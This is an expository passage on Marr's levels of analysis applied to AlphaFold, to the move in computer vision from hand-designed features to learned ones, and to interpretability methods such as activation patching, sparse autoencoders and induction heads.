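Writing a large program can make a clean theory harder to find, because any program involves a "mound of small administrative decisions" that may hide the decisions that would reveal the theory. Dev's stereo network illustrates this, although Marr did not use it for this purpose in the essay. Its mistaken assumption about surfaces lay in the choice of which matches should inhibit one another, which looks like a detail of the wiring.

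Since the only virtue of a Type 2 theory may be that it works, Marr held that "it is interesting only if it does". He thought most of the well-known early AI programs were either too simple to be interesting as Type 1 theories or performed too poorly to be taken seriously as Type 2 theories. Perhaps the only real success was David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings of scenes with shadows.

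Marr advised concentrating for now on problems that probably have Type 1 solutions. Partridge (2010), in *Levels of theory*, reads this as a suggestion to limit AI research, at least initially. But Marr also warned against insisting on a clean theory for every stage of perception, because some stages may not have one.

### Protein folding and AlphaFold

Marr's leading candidate for a Type 2 theory was predicting how a protein will fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape into which the chain folds. Many forces act on the chain as it moves. Marr wrote that only a few of the possible interactions are important at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage of the folding. The most promising work of the time, by Michael Levitt and Arieh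 Warshel, simulated the chain in detail and let it move until it reached a stable shape.

One short statement about protein folding looks like a theory: a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on its sequence and its shape. In principle, one could calculate the energy of every possible shape and choose the lowest, but as with exhaustive search in chess, there are far too many possibilities to check. The need for search can't be the only reason to doubt that this statement is a short theory, because Marr's theory of stereo vision also leaves the search for a solution to the algorithm. But the stereo rules take a few lines to state, while a protein's energy depends on many interactions and is hard to approximate accurately without a lot of computation.

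AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by the company DeepMind, was trained on measured protein structures instead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a blind test held in 2020. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

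AlphaFold receives the protein's sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives. The relatives' sequences contain clues about which amino acids touch. If one of two touching amino acids mutates, natural selection may favour a compensating mutation in the other, so the two positions tend to change together. The network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of positions, and updates the entries in groups of three because distances in space must be consistent. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C. Another part of the network turns the table into coordinates.

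Jumper and colleagues removed various components of AlphaFold and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The network also predicts hydrogen bonds effectively, although its designers gave it no formula for scoring them.

### Evidence for a learned energy function

In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) tested whether AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function. They used "energy" loosely, for any function whose best value is near the true structure and which generally tracks how likely the protein is to adopt a given shape. They hypothesized that AlphaFold uses related sequences to find roughly the right shape, then refines it with the learned function.

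They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence, without related sequences, and a candidate structure. They blanked out the candidate's own sequence and most of its side chains so that these could not reveal the answer. They then scored the candidate by combining AlphaFold's confidence in its output with the output's similarity to the candidate. Across 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidates of varying quality, the score's average rank correlation with true quality was 0.925. A network designed for this task reached 0.831, and Rosetta, a hand-written energy function, reached 0.760.

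AlphaFold predicted the same proteins badly when it had no related sequences or candidate structure to start from. Its average score was 0.408, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is a common threshold for having the same overall fold. So it could recognise good structures that it could not find. This is fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis, but Roney and Ovchinnikov did not extract a formula, and a function can rank structures well without a short description.

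### What researchers have found inside folding networks

*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three networks to see how each chooses between a helix and a hairpin, a shape in which two stretches of the chain lie side by side and run in opposite directions. ESMFold works from a single sequence, OpenFold reproduces AlphaFold 2, and Boltz-1 resembles the later AlphaFold 3.

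They copied activations from a protein with a hairpin into the same network while it processed a protein with helices, and also did the reverse. Copying all the relevant activations in the network's 48 main blocks changed the shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. For the successful cases, they then copied activations one block at a time. Activations for individual amino acids had an effect only in early blocks, while those for pairs began to have an effect at about block 25. All three networks showed this pattern.

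The early blocks pass on chemical information, including electric charge. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates positive from negative amino acids. Shifting one helix's activations along this direction and its neighbour's the opposite way made some proteins fold into hairpins, consistent with opposite charges attracting. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart. In the late blocks, the activations for each pair of amino acids encode the distance between them, and shifting these activations towards the spacing found in real hairpins also produced hairpins.

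These results connect the network's computation to a fact about the world, as a computational theory must. But they cover only short stretches of chain, and some of the altered structures were physically impossible, with overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain.

In a wider survey, *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced links between learned features in ESMFold and reported that known biochemistry supports about 73% of them. One supported link runs from the amino acid leucine to contacts between distant parts of the chain. Leucine tends to lie in a protein's interior, where distant parts meet. One unsupported link runs from helix contacts to valine, although valine disfavours helices. Unsupported links may be errors of the method, quirks of the network, or regularities that biochemists have not described.

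### Does AlphaFold confirm Marr's guess?

If AlphaFold had learned the physics of folding, drastic changes to a sequence should usually change the predicted structure. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with substitutes chosen to be disruptive. Even with 40% of the sequence altered, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. It also failed to respond reliably to mutations that make certain proteins switch folds in experiments. ESMFold's predictions changed with far fewer substitutions.

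Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, found similar behaviour with ATP, a small molecule that binds to many proteins. They replaced every amino acid in one binding site with glycine, which removed several of the charges that held the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks still placed the ATP in that site.

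Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorised structures. Recalling a similar sequence can't be the full explanation, since proteins without a close relative in the training data gave the same result. The selection of training examples may also matter. Most measured structures come from proteins that fold stably, so a network trained on them has had little chance to learn what ruins a fold. This is compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's result, which concerned AlphaFold 2 and natural sequences, because a function can rank shapes for natural proteins very well and still be a poor guide to the physics.

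AlphaFold also solves a somewhat different problem from the one Marr described. It predicts the final structure, not the process of folding, and it uses evolutionary evidence from related sequences. Part of this problem has a short theory: amino acids that touch tend to mutate together, and the distances between amino acids must be possible in three-dimensional space. These facts constrain the solution much as uniqueness and continuity do in stereo vision, and researchers knew them before they built AlphaFold. Marr had warned that a clumsy program might conceal a simple theory of "one or more related problems", and predicting structure from a family of sequences seems to be such a problem.

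Marr's guess that protein folding has no short theory still looks reasonable for the physics of folding. AlphaFold passes his practical test for a Type 2 theory, but its weights could still contain a simpler one. Charge and distance may be two pieces of that simpler theory, but Marr doubted that anyone could shorten the account of how such influences interact, not that each could be understood individually. Good evidence against him would be a compact formula, extracted from the network, that ranked candidate structures about as well as the network does and also predicted which mutations destroy a fold.

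## Vision researchers' demand for theory and the move to learned features

AlphaFold's learned score ranked protein structures better than a hand-written energy function did. Computer vision had gone through a similar change from 2012, when networks that learned their own features overtook programs built on hand-designed ones. Some vision researchers felt the field was giving up on explanation. A few wanted a computational theory in Marr's sense, but most of the recorded complaints are about something else.

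### Marr's verdict on neural networks

In a two-page book review for *Science* in 1975, Marr criticized neural networks as theories of the brain. He complained, in a line Poggio later quoted, that "the primary unresolved issue is what functions you want implemented, and why". He thought a theory that didn't answer this was worthless unless it stuck closely to what physiologists knew about a particular part of the brain and made surprising, testable predictions.

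Marr had reached this view by giving up on his own early work. *David Marr*, a short biography by Edelman and Vaina, describes his early theories as treating the brain as a device for recognising statistical patterns among a huge number of elementary features. His 1970 theory of the neocortex assumed that where some properties tend to occur together, other useful properties probably go along with them, as egg-laying goes along with feathers and beaks. But the theory did not address a specific task, and Marr admitted that it was "once removed" from anything the cerebrum might actually do. In 1972 he proposed an inverse square law for theoretical research, under which a theory twice as general is worth a quarter as much.

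The 1975 verdict is only that a working network would not by itself be a theory of the brain. It doesn't predict that networks will fail to recognise objects. Not all network modellers took it as hostile. Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, credits Marr's emphasis on the computational level with influencing what was then the latest generation of network models.

### Features, mimicry and theorems

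Marr wrote chapter 7 of *Vision*, *In Defense of the Approach*, as a conversation with an imaginary objector. The objector asks what went wrong with the old idea of recognising objects by their features. Its proponents had hoped that a program could measure some features of an image, treat the measurements as the coordinates of a point, and find that objects of one kind fall in one convex region, meaning a region that contains every point between any two of its points.

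Marr replied that the visual world is too complex for this. The same object produces very different images in different light or from different positions. It is hard to say what the features should be even for printed numerals, because a 5 can turn gradually into a 6 as a corner disappears and a gap narrows.

To see the problem with convexity, suppose a program measures the brightness of the ink and of the paper on a scale from 0 to 1. Black print on white paper gives (0, 1) and white print on black paper gives (1, 0). Halfway between them is (0.5, 0.5), a blank grey sheet, so readable pages do not form a convex region. Marr thought a program could either use a more complicated decision rule, in which each question depends on the answers so far, or use a better representation. In this example, a better representation is the size of the difference between the two brightnesses, which is 1 for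 both kinds of print and 0 for the blank sheet.

Marr thought the better representation mattered more for vision, and deep learning researchers agree. In his lecture slides *Computer Perception With Deep Learning*, LeCun (2013) equates deep learning with learning representations. But Marr expected researchers to find the representation by analysing the problem.

The chapter also explains why a program that works might not satisfy Marr. Before people understood flight, they built imitation wings and flapped them. Marr called this the mimicry phase and thought much of artificial intelligence was still in it. One of his examples was ELIZA, an early conversation program that its own author had come to see as mimicry. For a genuine module of vision, such as stereo, Marr said that one can prove theorems showing that it will always work in the real world. "Always" is too strong even for his own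 proof about stereo, but it shows that he wanted a guarantee that follows from facts about the world.

Marr agreed with the objector that the best theory of a process might be hard to run on neurons, and that the brain might therefore use a simpler version. He thought this had probably happened with judging shape from shading. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for that problem that a computer can solve in simple cases, but people are not very good at it and may rely on crude assumptions that are often false. Marr still considered Horn's theory indispensable for discovering which assumptions people use. On this view, a correct theory of a task need not describe what any particular system, such as a trained network, computes.

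### Geometry before 2012

Vision researchers had a substantial body of theory long before they had good object recognition. Joseph Mundy, in *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era* (2006), reviews four decades in which most researchers tried to recognise objects from exact descriptions of their shape. A known shape's geometry determines how it looks from any viewpoint, and its outline changes fairly little with the lighting. Early researchers restricted themselves to a "blocks world" of flat-sided solids on a plain background. A robot at MIT looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy of it from a loose pile. Mundy could not readily think of a comparable achievement by a modern recognition system.

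Blocks-world research ended because its methods needed assumptions that real scenes don't satisfy. Even a plain block can cause problems, because the brightness of a matt surface depends on the angle at which light strikes it. If light strikes two adjoining faces at the same angle, they are equally bright and the image shows no edge between them. A program then has to fill in the missing edge using prior assumptions about the object.

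Another proposal was to store every distinct view of an object in a network called an aspect graph. For a flat-sided solid, the size of the graph can grow as n⁹, where n measures the solid's complexity, so doubling n can multiply the size by 512. An aspect graph is impractical for a golf ball, because from close up each dimple creates more views, none of which matters for recognising the ball.

The geometry in this work was correct. It explained how a given shape produces an image, but it explained much less about what the images of all chairs, or all trees, have in common. Mundy recounts that by 2006 the field had moved towards statistical learning from the appearance of small image patches.

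Marr's own theory of what vision is for was also out of favour by then. In June 2012, a few months before the success of deep networks, Edelman wrote in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined* that none of the vision methods that worked tried to reconstruct the scene before recognising what was in it. He approved of this because a complete list of surfaces and their positions would be nearly as hard to interpret as the original image, and it would not pick out "something to swat a fly with". He proposed instead that vision extracts opportunities for action, largely by comparing what one sees with what one has seen before. But like Marr, he wanted research to start from a clear hypothesis at the computational level.

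### Two hand-designed features

The features that succeeded geometry contained different amounts of theory, and two of the most widely used, SIFT and HOG, make a good comparison.

David Lowe introduced SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, in 1999 and described it fully in 2004. He had earlier built one of the geometric systems covered in Mundy's history. SIFT finds points in one photograph that it can find again in another of the same thing taken from a different distance or in different light.

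The distance to an object is not known in advance, so neither is the size of its details in the image. SIFT therefore analyzes the image at many levels of blur. The choice of filter comes from scale-space theory, which Jan Koenderink, Tony Lindeberg and others had developed. They required that blurring treat every position and every scale alike, and that more blurring never create new detail. Only the Gaussian satisfies suitable versions of these requirements. Marr and Hildreth had arrived at the same filter by a different argument, that brightness changes have local causes.

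SIFT subtracts each blurred copy of an image from a slightly more blurred one, which closely approximates applying Marr and Hildreth's ∇²G filter multiplied by σ². It keeps a point if the result there is higher than at all 26 neighbours or lower than at all 26. Eight of these neighbours are at the same amount of blurring, and nine are at each of the two adjacent amounts.

One can check on a simple shape that this copes with distance. At the centre of a bright disc of radius R on a dark background, the size of the filter's response is

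(R²/σ²) exp(−R²/2σ²)

The response is greatest when the disc exactly fills the filter's central region, at σ = R/√2. A disc with a radius of 10 pixels gives its strongest response at a σ of about 7. Viewed from half the distance, the disc has a radius of 20 pixels and gives an equally strong peak response at a σ of about 14. The program finds the same point both times and determines how large a patch to examine around it.

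SIFT then describes the patch with a 4 × 4 grid of histograms, each recording how much the brightness changes in each of eight directions, for a total of 128 numbers. It measures directions relative to the main direction in the patch, so rotating the camera has little effect. Changes in lighting also have little effect, because SIFT records differences in brightness. If three pixels have brightnesses 10, 20 and 40, the differences are 10 and 20, and they stay the same if 50 is added to every pixel. Doubling every pixel doubles the differences, but SIFT corrects for this by scaling the 128 numbers to a fixed length.

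Much of this follows from facts about cameras and light, but Lowe chose other parts by testing, including the grid size, the number of directions and a limit on how large any entry can be.

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) in 2005 as a way to find people in photographs. HOG divides a 64 × 128 pixel window into small cells, makes a histogram of edge directions in each cell, and adjusts the contrast over overlapping groups of cells. A classifier then multiplies each of the resulting 3,780 numbers by a weight learned from examples and adds the products.

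Dalal and Triggs tried many variants of each step and kept what worked. The results sometimes went against what one might expect from the theory of edges. For example, blurring the image first with a σ of 2 pixels reduced the share of people the program found from 89% to 80% at the same rate of false alarms. Dalal and Triggs offered reasons for some of their findings. Ignoring whether an edge goes from dark to light or from light to dark improved detection, presumably because both clothes and backgrounds can be dark or light. The best cells were 6 to 8 pixels wide, about the width of a limb in their images. These are facts about the environment of the kind Marr wanted, but Dalal and Triggs found them after the experiments had settled the design.

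SIFT therefore comes with a partial computational theory of one task, matching views of the same physical patch, while HOG has only fragments of a theory. Neither has a theory of what makes something a person or a chair, and HOG relies on learned weights for that distinction. LeCun's slides describe this combination of fixed features and a trainable classifier as the standard model of pattern recognition since the late 1950s. The feature designers thus knew a good deal about which changes in an image a program should ignore, but much less about which patterns identify an object. The field therefore lost less theory than the phrase "hand-designed" suggests when networks began to learn the features as well.

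### The turn of 2012

In October 2012, researchers at a vision conference in Florence heard the results of a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Geoffrey Hinton recalls in his Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, that the standard systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%. A network from his own laboratory, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16%, and similar networks had reached 5% by 2015. One researcher quoted in CVPR Daily remembered the change as "a major tsunami".

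*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the neural network revival, quotes an anonymous vision researcher's account of the meeting. He said his colleagues believed they had to be able to explain every design choice, but they were being shown a black box with 100 million parameters. Someone asked whether the network's answer would stay the same if the image moved. The student presenting the network did not understand the question, and LeCun answered for him.

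LeCun could have answered the demand for theory by pointing to the design of the convolutional networks he had developed, which apply the same learned feature detector at every position in the image. As Hinton explains, this builds in the idea that a feature useful in one place will be useful in another. People put this small piece of computational theory into the network, which learned the rest through training.

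The clearest demand for a theory came from a reviewer of a paper rejected by CVPR, the leading vision conference. LeCun and his co-workers had submitted a network for labelling the regions of an image. By Hinton's account, it beat the best existing results, but the reviewer objected that it "tells us nothing about computer vision because everything's learned". Hinton says the field then believed in thinking about the nature of the task, preferably writing down some equations, working out the computations, and only then building something to see whether it worked. This order of work is close to Marr's own.

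Hinton tells the story to show how wrong the reviewer was, so it may make the opposition look more rigid than it was. The people Cardon and colleagues interviewed had also taken part in the revival of neural networks. A large share of the evidence about what opponents of neural networks thought therefore comes from the researchers whose approach prevailed.

### Three different demands

People who complained that nobody understood these networks may have wanted a theory of the task, a system whose steps people can inspect, or failures that people can predict. Getting one of these would not necessarily provide the others.

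If Hinton's account is fair, the CVPR reviewer wanted a theory of the task. Accurate results couldn't answer the reviewer's objection, because a network might label every region correctly without helping people understand what makes the labelling possible.

The colleagues in Cardon's account mainly wanted to inspect and justify the steps. So did some researchers during an earlier period of interest in neural networks. In an interview with Computer Vision News (2018), Roy Davies recalled that in the 1990s people did not know what the networks were "thinking" and gradually went back to conventional algorithms. He also said the networks were unreliable, which alone may have been enough to make people switch back.

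HOG largely satisfies this wish without supplying a theory. One can follow an image through every step, and the learned weights show that the detector relies mostly on the outlines of the head, shoulders and feet. This explains how the program decides, but not why those outlines are enough to distinguish people from everything else in a street, or when they won't be enough. Conversely, if someone trained an opaque network to match stereo images, Marr's facts about surfaces would still explain why the matching problem has a solution.

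Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu were more concerned with failures. Their 2019 article in The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, describes how researchers added a guitar to a picture of a monkey in a jungle. The network then mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and jungles contain more birds than guitars. In another test, a sofa-detection network's score ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 (perfect) depending on the camera's position.

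Such tests can make a network's failures predictable even if no one understands the network, provided researchers can vary the relevant factors one at a time. Yuille and Liu think this is feasible for stereo, because a few hazards account for the failures and computer graphics can generate them all. They doubt that it will work for most visual tasks, where objects, backgrounds and obstructions combine in too many ways for any dataset to cover. They would prefer models built from explicit parts, whose errors people could diagnose. A theory of the task also helps researchers predict failures. From Marr's analysis of stereo, they can tell that a tangle of wire will cause trouble before anyone tests a program on one.

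Being able to explain a mistake afterwards is worth less than either. In ECCV Daily (2020), a researcher remembers showing visitors a program that searched for pictures of tigers and also returned a pumpkin. The researcher could explain the mistake, because the pumpkin was orange and had small stripe-like marks, but the visitors immediately lost faith in the system.

Computer vision researchers probably did not care a great deal about having a theory of the task, judging by their response to AlexNet. Hinton says that the leaders of the field looked at the contest results, admitted that they had been wrong, and switched within a year. AlexNet gave them no theory, its steps were harder to inspect than those of HOG, and nobody could predict its failures, but it made far fewer errors. Yuille and Liu's article shows that some researchers still wanted more than low error rates, but for most, the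 results evidently outweighed the desire for an explanation.

### Poggio's revised levels

Poggio, who had devised the levels with Marr, responded to the rise of machine learning by adding to them. His revised list of May 2012 has five levels, which from top to bottom are evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware. He thought it was a surprising omission that Marr's book on vision included so little about how an organism gets its abilities.

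Poggio mainly wanted to capture what scientists had come to count as understanding, which he thought had changed over the previous three decades, partly because of machine learning. Someone can build a machine that learns to recognise objects without knowing which algorithm it ends up using or which facts about the world it exploits. The success of machine learning, for instance in vision systems for cars, suggested to Poggio that researchers could solve hard problems in vision "without a computational and algorithmic understanding". He said this was often an oversimplification, but "not completely far off". Some of his colleagues went further and argued that understanding how a system learns is enough to explain it. Poggio disagreed and wrote that a scientist's full understanding still requires every level.

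In the same essay, Poggio dismisses deep networks as probably "just a distraction", citing Marr's 1975 complaint. He was discussing which theories of learning could help to explain the brain, and a network can be excellent engineering without doing that. His remark is therefore consistent with deep networks soon becoming the best example of solving vision problems without understanding the solution. As a forecast of what would matter in computer vision, however, it proved wrong within about five months.

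Poggio's alternative shows what a computational theory of object recognition might look like. He estimated that a single object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images: a factor of 1,000 for its position, 1,000 for rotation in depth, 10 for rotation within the image and 10 for size. A category such as dogs has perhaps 100 to 1,000 distinguishable types, so most of the variation comes from the viewpoint. On this theory, the main task of the brain's object-recognition pathway is to compute a description of each object that stays the same when the viewpoint changes. A learner that started from such a description might need one example of a face instead of 100 million.

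This states a function and gives a reason for computing it. Poggio also used it to explain why the visual cortex has many stages. The figure of 100 million is exaggerated, because it assumes that a learner who sees an object in one position learns nothing about how it looks a fraction of a degree away, but the argument holds as long as the saving is large.

Poggio published two objections to his new levels alongside the essay. Keith Nishihara, Marr's collaborator on the theory of shape, pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so he would place it beside vision, each with three levels, rather than above it. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution isn't just another learning algorithm. If evolution and learning differ only in their algorithms, the difference belongs at the algorithmic level. He also couldn't see how anyone could completely describe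 a system at the "learning" level, as should be possible at each of Marr's levels, so adding it would change what "level" means.

Nishihara and Leibo seem to be right, because Marr's levels are different questions about one process, and training is a different process from the one it produces. Training an image classifier takes labelled photographs as input and produces weights. Its goal is to make few errors, its algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the errors and then adjusts all the weights together, and it runs on graphics processors. The finished classifier takes one photograph and outputs a name. Someone could answer all three questions about the training without answering any of them about the classifier, unless the goal of training also explains what the classifier computes, which is a separate argument. Poggio admitted that other arrangements might be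 logically better than his, but his list may well be an accurate description of what scientists now accept as understanding.

By 2021 Poggio had become more favourable to neural networks, but stricter about what would count as explaining the brain. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, a preface to a Chinese translation of Marr's book, Poggio (2021) says that Marr was perhaps exaggerating somewhat in 1975. He mentions MarrNet, a network that reconstructs the shapes of objects using Marr's 2½-D sketch. But he denies that a network explains the visual cortex just because it recognises objects well. Researchers had found a reasonable match between the activity of cortical cells and that of units in networks such as AlexNet. Poggio found this encouraging but far from enough, because the brain almost certainly doesn't learn by the method that trains those networks. He now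 thought that Marr's levels do not strictly apply to the brain, in the sense that nobody can study one of them in isolation and expect to succeed.

Poggio's doubts are about networks as models of something else, so they carry less weight when the goal is to explain the network itself. It is as worthwhile now as it was in 1975 to ask which functions the network implements and why it implements those functions.

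## Which level a circuit explanation belongs to

Researchers who study trained networks often say which of Marr's levels their work belongs to, but they disagree about where circuits belong. Some place them at the algorithmic level and others at the implementational level, and in one classification the whole network counts as implementation. Part of this disagreement is only about words, but the rest matters because someone can know where something happens in a network without knowing how.

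### Rival classifications

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. The computational level is the goal of choosing actions that earn the most reward. The algorithmic level is Q-learning, a procedure for estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. The neural network that produces these estimates belongs to the implementational level, together with the software. But when they analyse a vision network on its own, they place the network at the algorithmic level and the chips that run it at the implementational level. Hamrick and Mohamed consider it an advantage that the levels can be applied to one part of a system in this way, and they expect readers to disagree with some of their classifications.

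Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that the DQN analysis describes the learning process, not what the trained network has learned. Without a way to interpret a trained network, they argue, one can apply the levels to it only trivially, by calling its activations the representations and a complete run of the network the algorithm. They think interpretability research can now do better, so they put it at the algorithmic level. It includes work on what the activations represent and work on the operations the network performs on those representations.

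In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi class a record of every step of a network's calculation as implementational, one level below the algorithmic. They call this record the "straightforward explanation" of the network's output. It exists for every network and every input, and it proves that the network gives that output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want a much shorter explanation that still matches the network's own intermediate steps, and they consider this match an algorithmic-level property.

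*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts circuits at the implementational level, along with activation patching and sparse autoencoders, two methods described below. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, July 2026) divides interpretability between the algorithmic and implementational levels.

| | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
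|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed, on DQN | Q-learning | The neural network and other software |
| Hamrick and Mohamed, on vision networks | The network | The chips |
| Davies and Khakzar | Learned features and the operations on them | The physical or software medium |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Short explanations that match the network's steps | Multiplications by the weights, and the chips |
| Ku and colleagues | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour | Units, circuits and learned features |
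| Keller and Eisenmann | Circuits | Single units |

Much of the disagreement goes away once people specify which system they are analysing and what they count as its physical parts. Hamrick and Mohamed analyse DQN as a program that learns, while Davies and Khakzar analyse the trained network. A network's physical parts may be chips or the units and weights that the chips simulate. McClamrock's proposal that one algorithm can implement another fits this case well. Multiplying activations by weights is part of the implementation for someone who studies a circuit, but an algorithm for the engineer who has to make a chip do it quickly.

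Ku and colleagues' classification is harder to reconcile with the others. They define the algorithmic level as the study of representations and processes, which is what features and circuits are supposed to reveal. But they seem to sort methods by discipline, with psychology at the algorithmic level and neuroscience at the implementational level. One of their algorithmic examples uses only behaviour. Models that take both images and text easily find an object that differs from everything around it. When the target is a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, the models' accuracy falls as the number of other objects grows. People have similar trouble, and Ku and colleagues infer that both people and models process many objects at once and sometimes confuse their features. This is a reasonable inference about an algorithm. Evidence from inside the model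 could also support it, and the inference would still be about an algorithm. Ku and colleagues do acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

It seems better to start from the question, as Zednik (2019) does in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He assigns "what" and "why" questions to the computational level, "how" to the algorithmic level and "where" to the implementational level, and then asks which of them a method can answer. A heatmap, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Zednik applies this to an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were taken in sunshine and those of enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A heatmap would probably highlight the clouds, which would help answer a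 "why" question by connecting the output to a regularity in the photographs. The heatmap helps only if people can recognise what the highlighted pixels show.

Zednik also accepts that one experiment can answer several questions. Researchers studying a network that generates pictures of churches found units whose activity correlated with trees in the pictures. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures. The result helps explain how the network produces a picture, and it would also show where this happens if particular pieces of hardware were dedicated to those units.

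### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which activations in a network determine a particular output. Lu and colleagues used it when they copied activations from one protein to another in a folding network. With a language model, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" (Austin) and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas (Sacramento).
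2. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the Dallas prompt, but at one layer and one word, replace the activations with the stored ones. Let the rest of the calculation continue as usual.
4. Check whether the answer has changed from Austin to Sacramento, then repeat the procedure for other layers and words.

If the answer changes, the activations at that place carry information the model uses to answer. This experiment can't show whether that information is about the city, the state or the capital, because all three differ between the two prompts. Suppose we copy the same activations into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas (Houston). The answer should change to Los Angeles if the activations represent the state, but there is no reason to expect that if they represent only the name of a capital.

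Patching can therefore be used at more than one level. The original experiment shows where some relevant information is, which is an implementational finding, while the follow-up tests an algorithmic claim about what the model represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that a group of activations matters, but not what the activations represent. One way to interpret them is to examine each unit separately. Keller and Eisenmann describe a project in which the language model GPT-4 wrote explanations for the units of a smaller model, GPT-2, such as that a unit responds to military words. The explanations matched the units' activity well for more than 1,000 units, but not for the vast majority. One reason is that many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

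A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to redescribe the activations of the network they are studying. It takes the activations from one layer and calculates a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, usually many more than there are units. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, which should give back the original activations. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating the strengths, to make this quantity small:

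(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The constant λ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations 3 and 4, and there are three candidate features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Giving the first two features strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. Using the third feature alone, with a strength of 5, also reconstructs it exactly. The penalty favours the description with one active feature.

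After training, researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and try to name what those inputs have in common. They can then strengthen or weaken the feature and see how the output changes. Ku and colleagues mention features that researchers have used this way to make a model more honest or have it play a role.

The numbers 3 and 4 don't show that the network itself uses one feature rather than two. The preference for few features comes from the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a sparse autoencoder means accepting a theory that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The theory may well be right, and changing a feature partly tests it, but the method alone can't establish it.

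In Marr's terms, a claim that a direction represents French text is at the algorithmic level, even though Ku and colleagues list the method under implementation. How much each unit contributes to that direction belongs to the implementational level.

### The induction head at three levels

Ku and colleagues' example of a component that researchers have identified by patching is the induction head. They say that induction heads implement in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. At each word of the text, a head compares the activations there with those at earlier words and copies information from the words that match best. (Models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words, but the difference doesn't matter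 here.)

Suppose the text so far is "Mira Voss met Ann. Mira". A model with an induction head is likely to predict "Voss". It can reach this answer in three steps:

1. Attach to each word a record of the word before it. "Voss" gets the record "Mira", "met" gets "Voss", and so on.
2. Compare the current word, "Mira", with all the earlier records. It matches the record attached to "Voss".
3. Copy the word with the matching record, and raise its probability of being the next word.

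This procedure is the algorithm, and two heads in different layers implement it. A head in an earlier layer creates the records by copying information from each word to the word after it. The induction head, in a later layer, does the matching and copying.

A program could make the same prediction without keeping records, by finding the earlier "Mira" and moving forward one word. We could tell the two algorithms apart by patching. If we replaced the record attached to "Voss" with "Ann", a model that relies on the records should stop predicting "Voss" after "Mira", but a model that moves forward from the earlier "Mira" should still predict it.

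At the computational level, the function is to predict whatever followed the current word last time. This is useful because documents repeat themselves. The surname Voss may be rare in English, but in a story that has already mentioned Mira Voss, it is a sensible guess after "Mira". If the story's words were shuffled, the same two heads could follow the same procedure, but their predictions would mostly be wrong. A full computational theory would also cover harder cases, such as when "Voss" has followed "Mira" once and "said" has followed it nine times. The best prediction then depends on how documents tend to repeat pairs of words.

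It is easier to assign levels to individual statements about the circuit than to the circuit itself:

| Statement | Level |
|---|---|
| Words that appear together once in a document tend to do so again. | Computational (why) |
| The circuit predicts the word that followed the current word last time. | Computational (what) |
| The activations at each word include a record of the previous word. | Algorithmic |
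| The circuit finds the record that matches the current word. | Algorithmic |
| A head in an early layer creates the records. | Implementational |
| Switching off a certain head makes predictions worse in repetitive text. | Implementational |

The statement that induction heads implement in-context learning doesn't fit in any row, because it links a part of the model to an ability without describing the procedure that connects them.

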